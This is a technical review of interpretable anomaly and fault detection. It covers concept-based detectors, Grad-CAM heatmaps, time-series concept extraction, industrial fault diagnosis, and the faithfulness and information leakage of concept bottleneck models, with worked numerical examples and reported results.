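In one photograph, the network mistook a window in a roof for a white car. PCX marked the detection as an outlier because the concept "white vehicle side windows" had far more relevance than in the nearest prototype. From this, an operator can see what probably confused the network. But it is a single example, and the researchers don't report how many false detections PCX caught or how many real cars it marked as outliers.

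### Making the explanation part of the score

Choi and colleagues explain an existing detector. Stropeni and colleagues instead calculate the score from concepts people can inspect, using a concept bottleneck to decide whether a picture contains an anomaly.

Stoica and colleagues use training pictures instead of named concepts. For each class other than the predicted one, their method finds a nearby example that the network assigns to that class. It averages the input's distances to these examples and divides the result by the input's distance from the average of the training data. For example, distances of 6 and 10 give a score of 8/4 = 2 if the input lies 4 from the average, while distances of 2 and 4 give a score of 3/6 = 0.5 if it lies 6 from the average. The method rejects inputs with low scores, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie nearer the boundaries between classes.

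The operator sees the most similar training pictures from the predicted class and from other classes. In one example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, although the 8 lay closer to some of the 2s. None of the pictures matched well, which suggested a new kind of digit. The method's average AUROC was 0.971 with a network trained on 100 everyday categories, compared with 0.829 for the best of eight other detectors. With ten categories, its lead was negligible. Stoica and colleagues present only case studies of the explanations, and Choi and colleagues didn't test theirs on users either, so neither study shows that the explanations improve operators' decisions.

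Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use comparison with a normal profile as the detector itself. They train a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers and store the average feature strengths for every class. A new picture's score is the cosine similarity between its features and the average for its predicted class, averaged over the layers. If the class average is (3, 4, 0), a picture with features (6, 8, 0) scores 1, because its features are twice as strong but in the same proportions. A picture with (3, 0, 4) scores 9/25 = 0.36, and an operator can see that the second feature is missing and the third is unexpected.

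With a vision transformer, a common type of image network, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.924 across eight collections of unfamiliar pictures, compared with 0.894 for the best alternative. With ResNet-50, its lead was only 0.003. Earlier layers were better for textures and artificially degraded pictures, while the last layer was best for some collections of new objects, so using several layers helps when nobody knows in advance what kind of unfamiliar input will appear.

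GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, named each feature based on the training pictures that activated it most. The researchers then asked it whether the names of the most active features fitted 200 familiar pictures, 200 pictures of unfamiliar things and 200 pictures of familiar things under changed conditions. The names fitted the familiar pictures more often than either other group, especially in later layers. This gap helps identify unfamiliar pictures, but it also makes the names least reliable for the pictures a detector should reject. If a bottle activates a feature named "dented rim", an inspector should treat the name as a sign of what the bottle resembles to the network, not as evidence of a dent.

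## Locating the fault: which sensor, moment, region or layer

An inspector who gets the reading "dented rim" knows what to look for, but not where on the can to look. Many networks keep information about location until late in their computation. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of a picture, so the top-left number in each of its feature maps corresponds to the top left of the picture. With sensor data, the layer applies the weights at successive points in time, so each number corresponds to a moment. Calculating an indicator separately at each position therefore gives the fault's location as well as its name. If the dent reading is 9 in one cell of an 8 by 8 grid and below 1 in all the others, the dent is probably in the matching part of the picture.

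The location is only approximate, because each activation depends on a stretch of the input, called its receptive field, which grows with every layer. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) reports a receptive field of 343 time steps for one version of InceptionTime, a network that classifies sensor recordings. A strong activation at one moment may therefore respond to something more than 100 steps earlier or later.

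### Grad-CAM and its coarse maps

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a widely used way of finding the regions that raise a class score. The method usually starts from the last convolutional layer. For each feature map, it calculates how fast the class score would rise with the activation at each position, and averages these gradients into a single weight. It then combines the maps:

heatmap = ReLU(weight₁ × map₁ + weight₂ × map₂ + …).

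Suppose the layer has two maps with four positions each. The first map is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 3 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If their weights for "dented" are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, so only the top left remains. The method then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture.

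Grad-CAM weights the activation maps differently for each class, so the same can may have one heatmap for "scratched" and a different one for another class. But for a given class, each map has only one weight for the whole picture. If the class score depends on a map in one corner but not in another, the heatmap can highlight both corners. In the original user study, Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, but that doesn't show that the highlighted regions are the right ones.

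The deepest layers usually have the coarsest maps. If a network reduces a 224 by 224 pixel picture to a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which could hide a small scratch. The problem is worse for vibrations, where the timing of the impacts identifies the fault. At 12,000 samples per second, a bearing with 80 impacts per second has 150 samples between impacts. After five layers that each halve the length, there is one position per 32 samples, which is enough to separate the impacts, but after eight there is only one per 256 samples, so neighbouring impacts merge.

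*Multilayer Grad-CAM* (2023) addresses this by calculating maps at several layers and adding them together, with a weight for each layer. The shallower layers provide precise timing, and the deeper ones provide patterns more closely tied to the fault. In the experiments, the combined map highlighted the repeated impacts in the vibration signal and the fault's characteristic frequency in the signal's spectrum. An engineer can use such a map to diagnose the fault by measuring the time between highlighted impacts. In the earlier bearing example, gaps of an eightieth of a second would indicate damage to the outer ring.

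### Concepts at each time step

A Grad-CAM heatmap is labelled only with its class. ECLAD-ts, a method from Holzapfel and colleagues, groups the stretches of a recording that the network represents similarly, so that a person can name each group.

The method takes activations from several layers and stretches each set to the length of the original recording. If the layers have 64, 128 and 256 numbers per position, every time step has a list of 448 numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts these lists, from many recordings, into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Each cluster is a concept. In a new recording, the method assigns every time step to the nearest centre and shades the stretches where each concept occurs.

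Several sensors may share the same time steps, so ECLAD-ts also scores each concept's importance for each sensor. It calculates how fast the gaps between the class scores would widen if the sensor's values rose, and adds up the results over the concept's time steps. It then averages these sums over recordings and rescales them to between −1 and 1. A negative score means the concept makes the network less certain of its answer. If a concept scored 0.9 for a force sensor and 0.1 for a temperature sensor, an engineer would know to look at the force sensor during the concept's time steps.

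Holzapfel and colleagues tested the method on artificial recordings in which they knew where the relevant shapes were. In one set, the first class had a shape in the first channel, the second had a shape in the second channel, and the third had neither. Of the four methods compared, only ECLAD-ts found concepts that matched the shapes in both time and channel. In a simpler set, one class contained a shape and the other only background. The networks classified these recordings perfectly, but the most important concept was uninterrupted background rather than the shape. Such a network might therefore classify a recording with any other interruption as if it contained the shape, and its accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this.

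ECLAD-ts was also applied to force measurements from a metal press, where a network separated normal production runs from faulty ones with 99.7% accuracy. Experts consider the slopes before a dip in the middle of the force curve most informative, and the method found separate concepts for the slopes, the dip and the background. In one misclassified recording, the network had represented a slope as the kind found in the other class, so an engineer would know which part of the curve to examine.

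The number of concepts strongly affects the results. Holzapfel and colleagues tried between 3 and 20, and chose the number for their illustrations by eye. With too few, a brief fault could end up in the same cluster as ordinary background.

### Following a fault through a chemical plant

In a chemical plant, a single fault can disturb dozens of sensors, so knowing which ones are abnormal may not be enough to identify the part that failed. *Interpretable Propagation Path Neural Network for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Nguyen and Chioua, 2024) presents a network whose structure follows the order in which faults spread. Nguyen and Chioua tested it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with 52 variables, including temperatures, pressures and valve positions.

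The first layer processes each variable separately, so each of its activations corresponds to one variable. Two further layers pass these activations from variable to variable, but only along the known path of a fault. For example, if a path has an arrow from a feed pipe to the reactor, a strong activation for the feed can activate the reactor's node in the next layer. The network has a separate set of these layers for each of eight faults and calculates each fault's score only from the variables on that fault's path. The paths come from earlier studies that inferred causes from plant data.

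One of the faults is a sudden loss of a raw material, feed A. Its published path runs from the feed's flow and valve through the reactor to the compressor. In one test, the network diagnosed this fault at the first reading, three minutes after it began. To see why, Nguyen and Chioua marked every node whose activation was more than five standard deviations above its normal average. In the first layer, these were the feed's flow and valve. In the second, they included the reactor pressure and several measurements of chemical composition, and in the third, the reactor's cooling-water valve.

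Much of this apparent spread of the fault through the plant may come from the network itself. The later layers pass signals along the path by design, so the reactor's node can become active because the feed is abnormal, even if the reactor pressure has not changed yet. The first layer is therefore safer for identifying abnormal sensors, because no signals have passed between variables at that point.

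Nguyen and Chioua's network classified 92.9% of the test samples correctly, compared with 95.5% for a network that used a map of the whole plant and 87.7% for an ordinary convolutional network. Limiting each fault to its own path probably discards some useful information. The method also requires faults with a known path, so the researchers used only eight of the plant's 20 faults. Two faults that follow the same path but develop differently, one suddenly and the other erratically, remain hard to tell apart.

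### A valve on a space launcher

Another approach is to measure how far each sensor departs from normal and train a classifier to recognise the fault from the overall pattern. Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, using only simulated data for a motor-driven valve that controls fuel flow in a space launcher's engine.

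Their autoencoder, trained only on healthy data, takes a tenth of a second of 14 signals, such as voltages, currents and positions. It compresses them to 16 hidden activations, then rebuilds the signals. Both the activations and the rebuilding errors, called residuals, summarize the valve's condition. The activations have no names, but the residuals can be averaged into one number per signal, so each number has the name of a physical measurement.

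The unnamed activations were slightly better at detecting faults, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.849 for the residuals. But the residuals were clearly better at identifying the fault, with an accuracy of 92% compared with 82%. Basora and colleagues therefore use the activations to raise the alarm and the residuals to diagnose the fault. Readable numbers were an advantage for diagnosis here, although the residuals are errors in the output, not hidden activations.

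The complete system identified the fault correctly in 92% and 94% of cases in two test sets. However, it had to distinguish only three faults: abnormal inertia, abnormal load on the valve, and abnormalities in all nine simulated physical properties at once. The researchers left out the other seven simulated faults because their data overlapped too much. The detector also missed 31% and 34% of the faulty runs, so in use those runs would not reach the diagnosis stage.

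None of the 14 signals directly measures inertia or load, so a large residual can't directly identify either as the source of the fault. The classifier has to learn which combinations of residuals each fault produces. Like the models that identify degraded engine components, it needs labelled examples of every fault it is meant to recognise.

### Detectors that find the failure but not the component

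Many anomaly detectors for sensor data add up the errors of individual sensors, so one possible way to locate a fault is to pick the sensor with the largest error. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, using a real cloud storage system with three storage servers. Each recording lasted 18 hours and included 171 measurements, such as disk activity and network traffic, taken every minute. Of the 215 recordings, 83 were normal. In the others, the researchers deliberately disconnected disks, disrupted a server's network connection or stopped storage programs called nodes, so they knew which component had failed.

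The researchers compared 18 detectors and selected three of the best to test how well they locate the affected measurements. OmniAnomaly reconstructs the recording, a convolutional network (CNN) predicts the next values, and KMeansAD compares each stretch with clusters of similar stretches. The researchers ranked the 171 measurements by their contribution to each detector's anomaly score. They graded the rankings with NDCG, which gives more credit for placing affected measurements near the top. If only one measurement is affected, ranking it first scores 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. The table shows the results for five of the nine types of failure.

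| Failure | Affected measurements | CNN | KMeansAD | OmniAnomaly | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disk | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| One server | 47 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gradual loss of a server's connection | 47 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Nodes on one server | 47 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Nodes on several servers at once | 101 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

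The detectors did about as well as a random ranking, and sometimes worse. They scored around 0.6 on the recordings in the last row, but about 59% of the measurements in those recordings were affected, so a random ranking did nearly as well.

The labels partly explain this. They mark only the measurements of the component that the researchers disrupted, but when one server becomes unreachable, about a third of all requests fail and traffic changes across the whole system. A detector therefore gets no credit for highlighting a real disturbance on another server. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because a failed disk usually has much smaller effects elsewhere, and all three detectors scored zero on single disks.

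The test covers only the simplest way of attributing a fault, which does not use hidden activations. Methods that do, such as Grad-CAM or ECLAD-ts, might perform better. But the test does show that a good detection score is no evidence that a detector can locate the fault.

### Timing faults by their sound

In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) tested how well the moment of a fault could be located in ten-second sound recordings of a wood-planing machine. The faults included broken, stuck and unevenly thick boards. In 46 faulty recordings, experts marked the seconds in which they could hear the fault.

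The researchers compared two autoencoders trained on normal sound. One learned to rebuild the whole spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is at each moment. The other, a masked autoencoder, learned to fill in small hidden patches covering about 30% of the picture. An ordinary autoencoder may learn to copy its input, including any fault, which leaves little error to locate. The masked autoencoder can't copy the hidden patches, so it has to learn how normal sound fits together. In use, both receive the complete spectrogram.

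For each autoencoder, six methods produced maps of the parts of the sound that contributed most to the error. Elrashid and colleagues reduced each map to its highest peaks over time and compared these with the experts' marks, using the F-score:

F = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

If the peaks fall in 6 of 10 marked seconds and in 4 unmarked ones, there are 6 hits, 4 misses and 4 false alarms, so the F-score is 12/20 = 0.6. The masked autoencoder's best F-score was 0.63, and the ordinary one's was 0.55. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best method and threshold on the same 46 recordings they used for scoring. The masked autoencoder was slightly worse at detecting faults, with an average AUROC of 0.864 over five training runs, compared with 0.885 for the ordinary one.

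A map can agree with the experts without showing what caused the detector's score. To test whether the highlighted parts of the sound caused it, the researchers replaced them with the autoencoder's own reconstruction, which should sound more normal, and measured the error again. They define faithfulness as the share of the error that disappears. If the error falls from 10 to 4, for example, faithfulness is 0.6. The masked autoencoder had higher faithfulness with all six methods.

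The simplest map, which shows the reconstruction error at each point, was the most faithful. The test favours this map, because replacing the points with the largest errors removes those errors almost by definition. Grad-CAM did worst overall, which is consistent with its coarse resolution when applied to the encoder's last convolutional layer. The researchers didn't test whether a shallower layer would have done better.

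### When the fault is a missing part

PatchCore's distance maps can show where a surface looks abnormal, but a missing part has no surface to highlight. For example, a bag may be one nut short even though every nut in it is perfect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion*, therefore combined two PatchCore detectors with three other scores. Two of these scores describe the overall mix of patterns in the picture, and the third uses a ready-made image model to count objects such as screws and nuts.

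The method divides each score by the value that only 1% of normal pictures exceed, so anything above 1 is unusual. To identify the type of anomaly, it adds up the amounts above 1 separately for structural anomalies, such as scratches, and logical anomalies, such as missing parts. If the two PatchCore scores, used for structural anomalies, are 1.2 and 0.9, the structural total is 0.2. If the other three scores, used for logical anomalies, are 1.1, 0.8 and 1.6, the logical total is 0.7, so the method reports a logical anomaly. It then reports which count differs most from normal, such as no labels where there should be two. For a structural anomaly, it shows the distance map instead.

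The method identified the correct type for 73.8% of anomalies on average, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two types. Accuracy ranged from 81.5% for breakfast boxes to 52.9% for boxes of pushpins, which is little better than guessing. One likely reason is that the two scores for the overall mix of patterns also respond to surface damage but always count as evidence for a logical anomaly.

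The 73.8% figure doesn't measure whether the method reported the right count or highlighted the right place. Li and colleagues give examples of both, but they also show two normal bags with identical contents in which the image model counted different numbers of nuts. An inspector should therefore recount the parts before acting on the explanation.

### Finding the layer where a mistake begins

When a network misclassifies a picture, an engineer may want to know at which layer its representation started to go wrong. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) describes a method that finds concepts at several layers and measures how these concepts influence one another.

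The method takes 50 pictures of one class and divides each into regions with similar activations. It starts at the deepest layer and splits the regions further at each shallower layer. It then clusters the regions from all the pictures at each layer and treats each cluster as a concept. In a network that recognises tow trucks, for example, one layer had concepts for wheels and for asphalt, and the next layer had a concept for a wheel on the road.

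The method measures the connection between two concepts by adapting TCAV, which tests how a step towards a concept changes a class score. The adapted version tests whether a small step towards "wheel" at the earlier layer brings the later activations closer to the centre of "wheel on the road". The strength of the connection is the share of examples for which it does. As a check, Kowal and colleagues moved activations away from the concepts they had found, which lowered accuracy faster than moving them in random directions. Analysing four layers takes about 15 minutes per class, but analysing all layers takes about 36 hours.

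They used the method to examine a picture of a tricycle that ResNet-50 had classified as a rickshaw. They found the concepts for both classes at four layers, divided the picture into regions and checked which class's concepts each region most resembled. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards.

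Kowal and colleagues say that this may have caused the error, but they did not test it by changing the hood's activations, and they examined only one mistake. The match shows which concepts the regions resembled, but not how much each region contributed to the answer.

### Why the signal and its cause can be in different places

In the Tennessee Eastman plant, a loss of feed A eventually changes the compressor's workload. If the workload reading were the first to cross its alarm threshold, a mechanic might needlessly take apart the compressor. The plant's controllers also respond to the shortage by moving valves, so a valve in an unusual position may be working correctly.

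Knowing which signal changed first can help locate the fault, but sensors differ in how quickly they respond and how often they report. The storage system takes one reading per minute, so a failure that spread within seconds would seem to affect every server at once. If somebody has already studied the fault, its known path can show the order in which it spread. For a new fault, the engineer has to work backwards from the disturbed sensor and inspect whatever feeds into it.

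The same problem arises inside a network, where each layer depends on the ones before it. The hood first resembled a rickshaw at the second layer examined, but that layer may have represented it correctly, since rickshaws have folding hoods. The fault could lie in a later layer that gives the hood too much weight, or in training data with too few hooded tricycles. If changing the hood's activations at the second layer examined corrected the answer, that would show that the hood contributed to the mistake, but not whether to adjust a later layer or collect more pictures.

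## Whether an indicator measures what its label says

An inspector who trusts a "dent" reading assumes that it responds to dents, wherever they are on the can and whatever the lighting. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) investigated why this assumption can fail in post-hoc concept bottlenecks. These models compute named readings from a frozen network's activations, and a small classifier is trained to predict the answer from those readings. The researchers call the readings faithful if they predict the true concepts as well as possible on the data where people will use the model. This definition doesn't cover whether the original network uses what the readings measure.

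### Accurate answers from meaningless readings

Developers often judge a concept bottleneck by the accuracy of its final answers. But a bottleneck can give accurate answers even if its readings are random weighted sums of the activations. Suppose two numbers, *z* = (3, 1), contain everything the network has computed about a can, and the readings are

*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ = 5 and 2*z*₁ − *z*₂ = 5.

Neither reading means anything on its own, but together they determine *z*. Adding the first reading to twice the second and dividing by 5 gives *z*₁ = 3. Subtracting the second from twice the first and dividing by 5 gives *z*₂ = 1. If the original network's defect score is *z*₁ − *z*₂, a new classifier can calculate the same score, 2, from the two readings. A developer could label the readings "dent" and "scratch" without changing any of the classifier's answers.

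Schmalwasser and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the activations vary along only *m* independent directions, *m* random readings are almost certain to determine them exactly, however many neurons the layer has. Real activations may instead lie near a curved surface with few dimensions. In that case, a related theorem implies that a moderate number of random readings roughly preserves the distances between activations. A classifier may, however, need more than a weighted sum of the readings to make use of this.

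On four image datasets, bottlenecks made of random readings approached the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck as the number of readings grew. Bottlenecks with real concepts did only marginally better than those with the same number of random readings. De Santis, Tong and colleagues limited how many concepts each decision can use, which makes it harder for a classifier to rebuild the activations. But the only direct check is to compare the readings with the true concepts.

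### A fixed rule in place of the trained classifier

To make that comparison, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a collection of artificial pictures that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues created in *Explaining Explainability* (2024) to test concept methods. Each test picture showed one object, such as a red striped square, and the task was to assign it to one of 36 classes. The researchers learned the concepts in several ways. From each set of readings, they predicted the class once with a trained classifier and once with a fixed rule that is always right if the concepts are right.

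| How the concepts were learned | Concepts correct | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, dissimilar pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels based on CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels based on DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

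Guessing would give about 3%. The trained classifier masks the bad readings because, unlike the fixed rule, it can learn whatever pattern they follow. If "red" is consistently high for blue objects, for example, the classifier learns that a high "red" reading means blue.

A high share of correct concepts can also be misleading. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any picture. If the 36 classes are all the possible combinations, answering "absent" every time would be right at least 70% of the time. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a description, often failed to detect the concepts at all. The high score for answering "absent" helps to explain how it could still lead to 85% correct concepts with almost no correct classes.

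The reverse also happened. One set of concepts, learned from fairly similar pictures with several objects, was right only 70% of the time, but the fixed rule scored 99%. The concept directions were nearly identical to the correct ones, so the readings probably put the pictures in the right order and only the thresholds were wrong. An engineer could correct the thresholds with a few labelled examples, but would have to learn the concept again if its direction were wrong.

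### Concepts learned from other pictures

Someone who has no labelled pictures of scratched cans might train a "scratch" indicator on photographs of car doors. Even if the word means the same thing in both settings, scratches on a curved, shiny can may produce different activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapted a theorem from earlier work on learning across different data. In their version, the error on the cans is at most the sum of four terms: the error on the car doors, a measure of the gap between the two sets of activations, an allowance for limited data, and the lowest combined error that any single rule could achieve on both. They assume that the last term is negligible because the concept keeps its meaning.

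An engineer can estimate the gap without any concept labels for the cans. This takes a simple classifier, the discriminator, trained to tell the two collections apart by their activations. If the discriminator's error rate is *ε*, the gap adds about 1 − 2*ε* to the limit. A discriminator that is wrong 45% of the time can barely separate the collections, so the gap adds only 0.1. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the gap adds 0.9, and the limit then allows almost any error. The estimate is therefore more useful for choosing between sources of concept pictures than for predicting how well a particular reading will work.

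On Elements, the estimated gap correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy between collections. The correlation was above 0.85 when the researchers compared bird photographs with Broden, a general collection of labelled pictures often used to learn concepts. But the bird test may make the method look better than it is, because the researchers took each concept's positive examples from one collection and its negative examples from the other. Any difference between the collections could then help separate "beak" from "no beak", so a large gap was especially likely to make the concept less accurate. Taking both kinds of example from the same collection should reduce this problem.

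Judging by the table, the most reliable remedy is to learn concepts from the same kind of pictures the task uses. Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest adapting the activations of one collection to match the other's, but they did not test this.

### Errors in machine-made labels

Having a vision-language model label the task's own pictures avoids the gap but introduces labelling errors. Their effect depends on whether they follow a pattern. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, about 75% of dented cans and 25% of undented ones are labelled "dented". A probe trained on many such labels will tend to give readings near 0.75 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups.

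Errors do more harm when they depend on something in the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that training on the faulty labels still finds the best weights if, for every activation, the average of

(given label − true label) × activation

is zero. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for two brightly lit cans and 0 for two others. If the labelling model mistakes both reflections for dents, the errors are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.5. Training therefore makes the "dent" reading respond to glare. If the model invents a dent on one bright can and misses a real one on the other, the errors are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the average is zero.

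The errors of all three labelling models correlated significantly with the activations, on Elements and for the 50 bird concepts tested, while random errors showed almost no correlation. The results give little support to the researchers' proposal to choose a labelling model by its average correlation. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), but the fixed rule ranked them in the opposite order. The size of the errors also matters, and the bottleneck with Grounding DINO's labels used a different training method.

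Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs, and the test used geometric shapes on a white background, so its 4% shouldn't be taken as typical. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared Grounding DINO's labels with correct ones on several image collections. On bird photographs, its precision (the share of its labels that were right) averaged 97%, and its recall (the share of true cases it found) averaged 90%. On artificial pictures of three-dimensional shapes, precision averaged 18% and recall 64%.

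CLIP's labels for the same artificial shapes had a precision of 32% and a recall of 30%. A bottleneck trained on CLIP's scores still reached an F-score of 0.96 at detecting a red pill-shaped object, so here too, accurate answers can hide inaccurate concepts. An engineer can find such problems by labelling a sample of pictures by hand and checking whether the labelling model's mistakes share a cause, such as glare. If they do, collecting more labels from the same model won't help.

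### Extra information in a correct reading

Leakage is the presence in a reading of information other than the concept it is labelled with. In Forest and colleagues' engine model, leakage made the fan reading rise although the fan was fine. It can also occur in a reading that identifies its concept perfectly. Suppose the "dent" reading is 0.91 for dented cans with a lid and 0.97 for dented cans without one. A threshold of 0.5 identifies every dent correctly, but the next stage can also use the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 to detect a missing lid, although no reading is labelled "lid". In the Elements test, the readings for concepts learned from the right pictures had no errors, yet the trained classifier still used extra information in them.

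*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures of leakage. Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than its true value does. Inter-concept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. In a single training run, concept-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by vectors instead of one number. A third design scored 0.002 but predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so low leakage does not show that the concepts explain the answer.

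Debole and colleagues tested for leakage with concepts that ought to be nearly useless for the task. They ranked the concepts by how strongly their true values correlated with the answer and, starting with the weakest, compared how well the true values and the model's readings predicted it. If the readings predict the answer better, they must contain information that the true values don't. On a leakage scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary bottleneck trained on labels from human experts scored 0.10 for birds and 0.41 for portraits, so expert labels don't prevent leakage.

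Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each reading for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. If the listed concepts aren't enough for the task, training even favours storing the missing information in the readings. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the readings reduced uncertainty about properties outside the concept list, once the true concepts were known. For example, if a wall is equally likely to be any of four colours and the readings narrow this to two, they remove half the uncertainty.

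The Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model (Minimal CBM) is designed to keep each reading from carrying information about other properties. It adds a penalty that pulls each reading towards a fixed value, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If all dented cans have nearly the same "dent" reading, that reading can't also show which ones lack a lid. The model also adds random noise to the readings, making small differences harder to exploit. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strictest version of the Minimal CBM. "Leakage" is the average share of uncertainty about unlisted, task-relevant properties that the readings remove.

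| Pictures | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, Minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (objects in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday categories) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty hardly changed how accurately the readings predicted their own concepts. But task accuracy collapsed on the first two collections, which shows that the listed concepts did not contain the answer and that the ordinary bottleneck's nearly perfect score depended on leakage. On everyday photographs, the penalty removed very little.

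The measure can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the measure fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still classified every object's shape correctly. The measure tracked floor and wall colours, so it would not have detected information about shape.

Leakage can distort the effect of correcting a reading. In the earlier example, an inspector who changes "dent" from 0.91 to 0.97 means to confirm the dent, but the new value would also signal to the next stage that the lid is missing. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase its error. The Minimal CBM with a weak or medium penalty improved most with corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal photographs, where leakage was low in every model, the designs performed almost equally.

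### Keeping leakage but making corrections work

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage makes a bottleneck impractical, because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. It calls leakage benign if it supplies what the list lacks and if correcting a concept still changes the part of the model that represents it. To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds to the training loss the error of the final answer when every concept is set to its true value. This rewards the model for using corrected concepts while letting it keep other information elsewhere.

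He tested this on bird photographs with only 22 concepts, using a hybrid bottleneck with 500 additional unnamed neurons. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck whose second stage had learned only from true concepts. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting concepts hardly helped a large hybrid without the extra term, but steadily improved the answers once the term was added.

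Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in the hybrid and the stricter model, nearly as many as in two training runs of the stricter model (4.5). Without the extra term, only 2.0 were the same. He concludes that the hybrid uses the named concepts much as the stricter model does. But this comparison doesn't measure the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, and the hybrid's extra 26 percentage points of accuracy had to come from information outside the 22 concepts.

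The hybrid is therefore a good choice for an inspector who wants to correct the model, but a weaker one for learning why the alarm sounded, because the named readings may not include the reason. With the strict bottleneck, a gap in the concept list at least shows up as lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may let a model exploit misleading cues or make corrections unreliable on new kinds of data.

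### Concept directions at different layers

Koh and colleagues point out that even if a probe accurately predicts a concept from an unmodified network's activations, it is unclear how to change those activations so that only this concept changes. Nicolson and colleagues studied what a concept activation vector (CAV) represents.

They first proved that CAVs for the same concept at two layers can have the same effect on the network only if the computation between the layers has a special form, which trained networks are unlikely to have. They found no pairs of CAVs with the same effect in the layers they tested, even when they searched for them directly.

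A concept's TCAV score for a class can depend on the layer. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although its CAV separated the examples with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but not at earlier layers.

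To measure such disagreements, Nicolson and colleagues took the share of layers whose score was higher than that of random CAVs, subtracted 0.5, doubled the result and ignored the sign. If six of eight layers score higher and two score lower, the result is 0.5. The result was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and for 14% of those tested in ResNet-50. They recommend calculating CAVs at several layers. If the layers disagree, an engineer shouldn't choose the layer that fits the expected explanation.

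### Directions that mix concepts

A CAV can also represent more than one concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on pictures in which colours and shapes varied independently, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. In the second network, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in more similar directions, and "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to that class. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so the researchers think it probably didn't use colour. But red could still have strengthened answers that would have been correct without it.

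Researchers recommend checking concept activation vectors (CAVs) by comparing their cosine similarity with how similar the concepts are in meaning. For example, the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" versions of the same property should not be especially similar. The researchers applied this check to a network that detects melanoma with an AUROC of 0.91. When the counterexamples were random pictures, the CAVs for medical concepts distinguished examples from counterexamples with only 50% to 65% accuracy. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60% to 75%.

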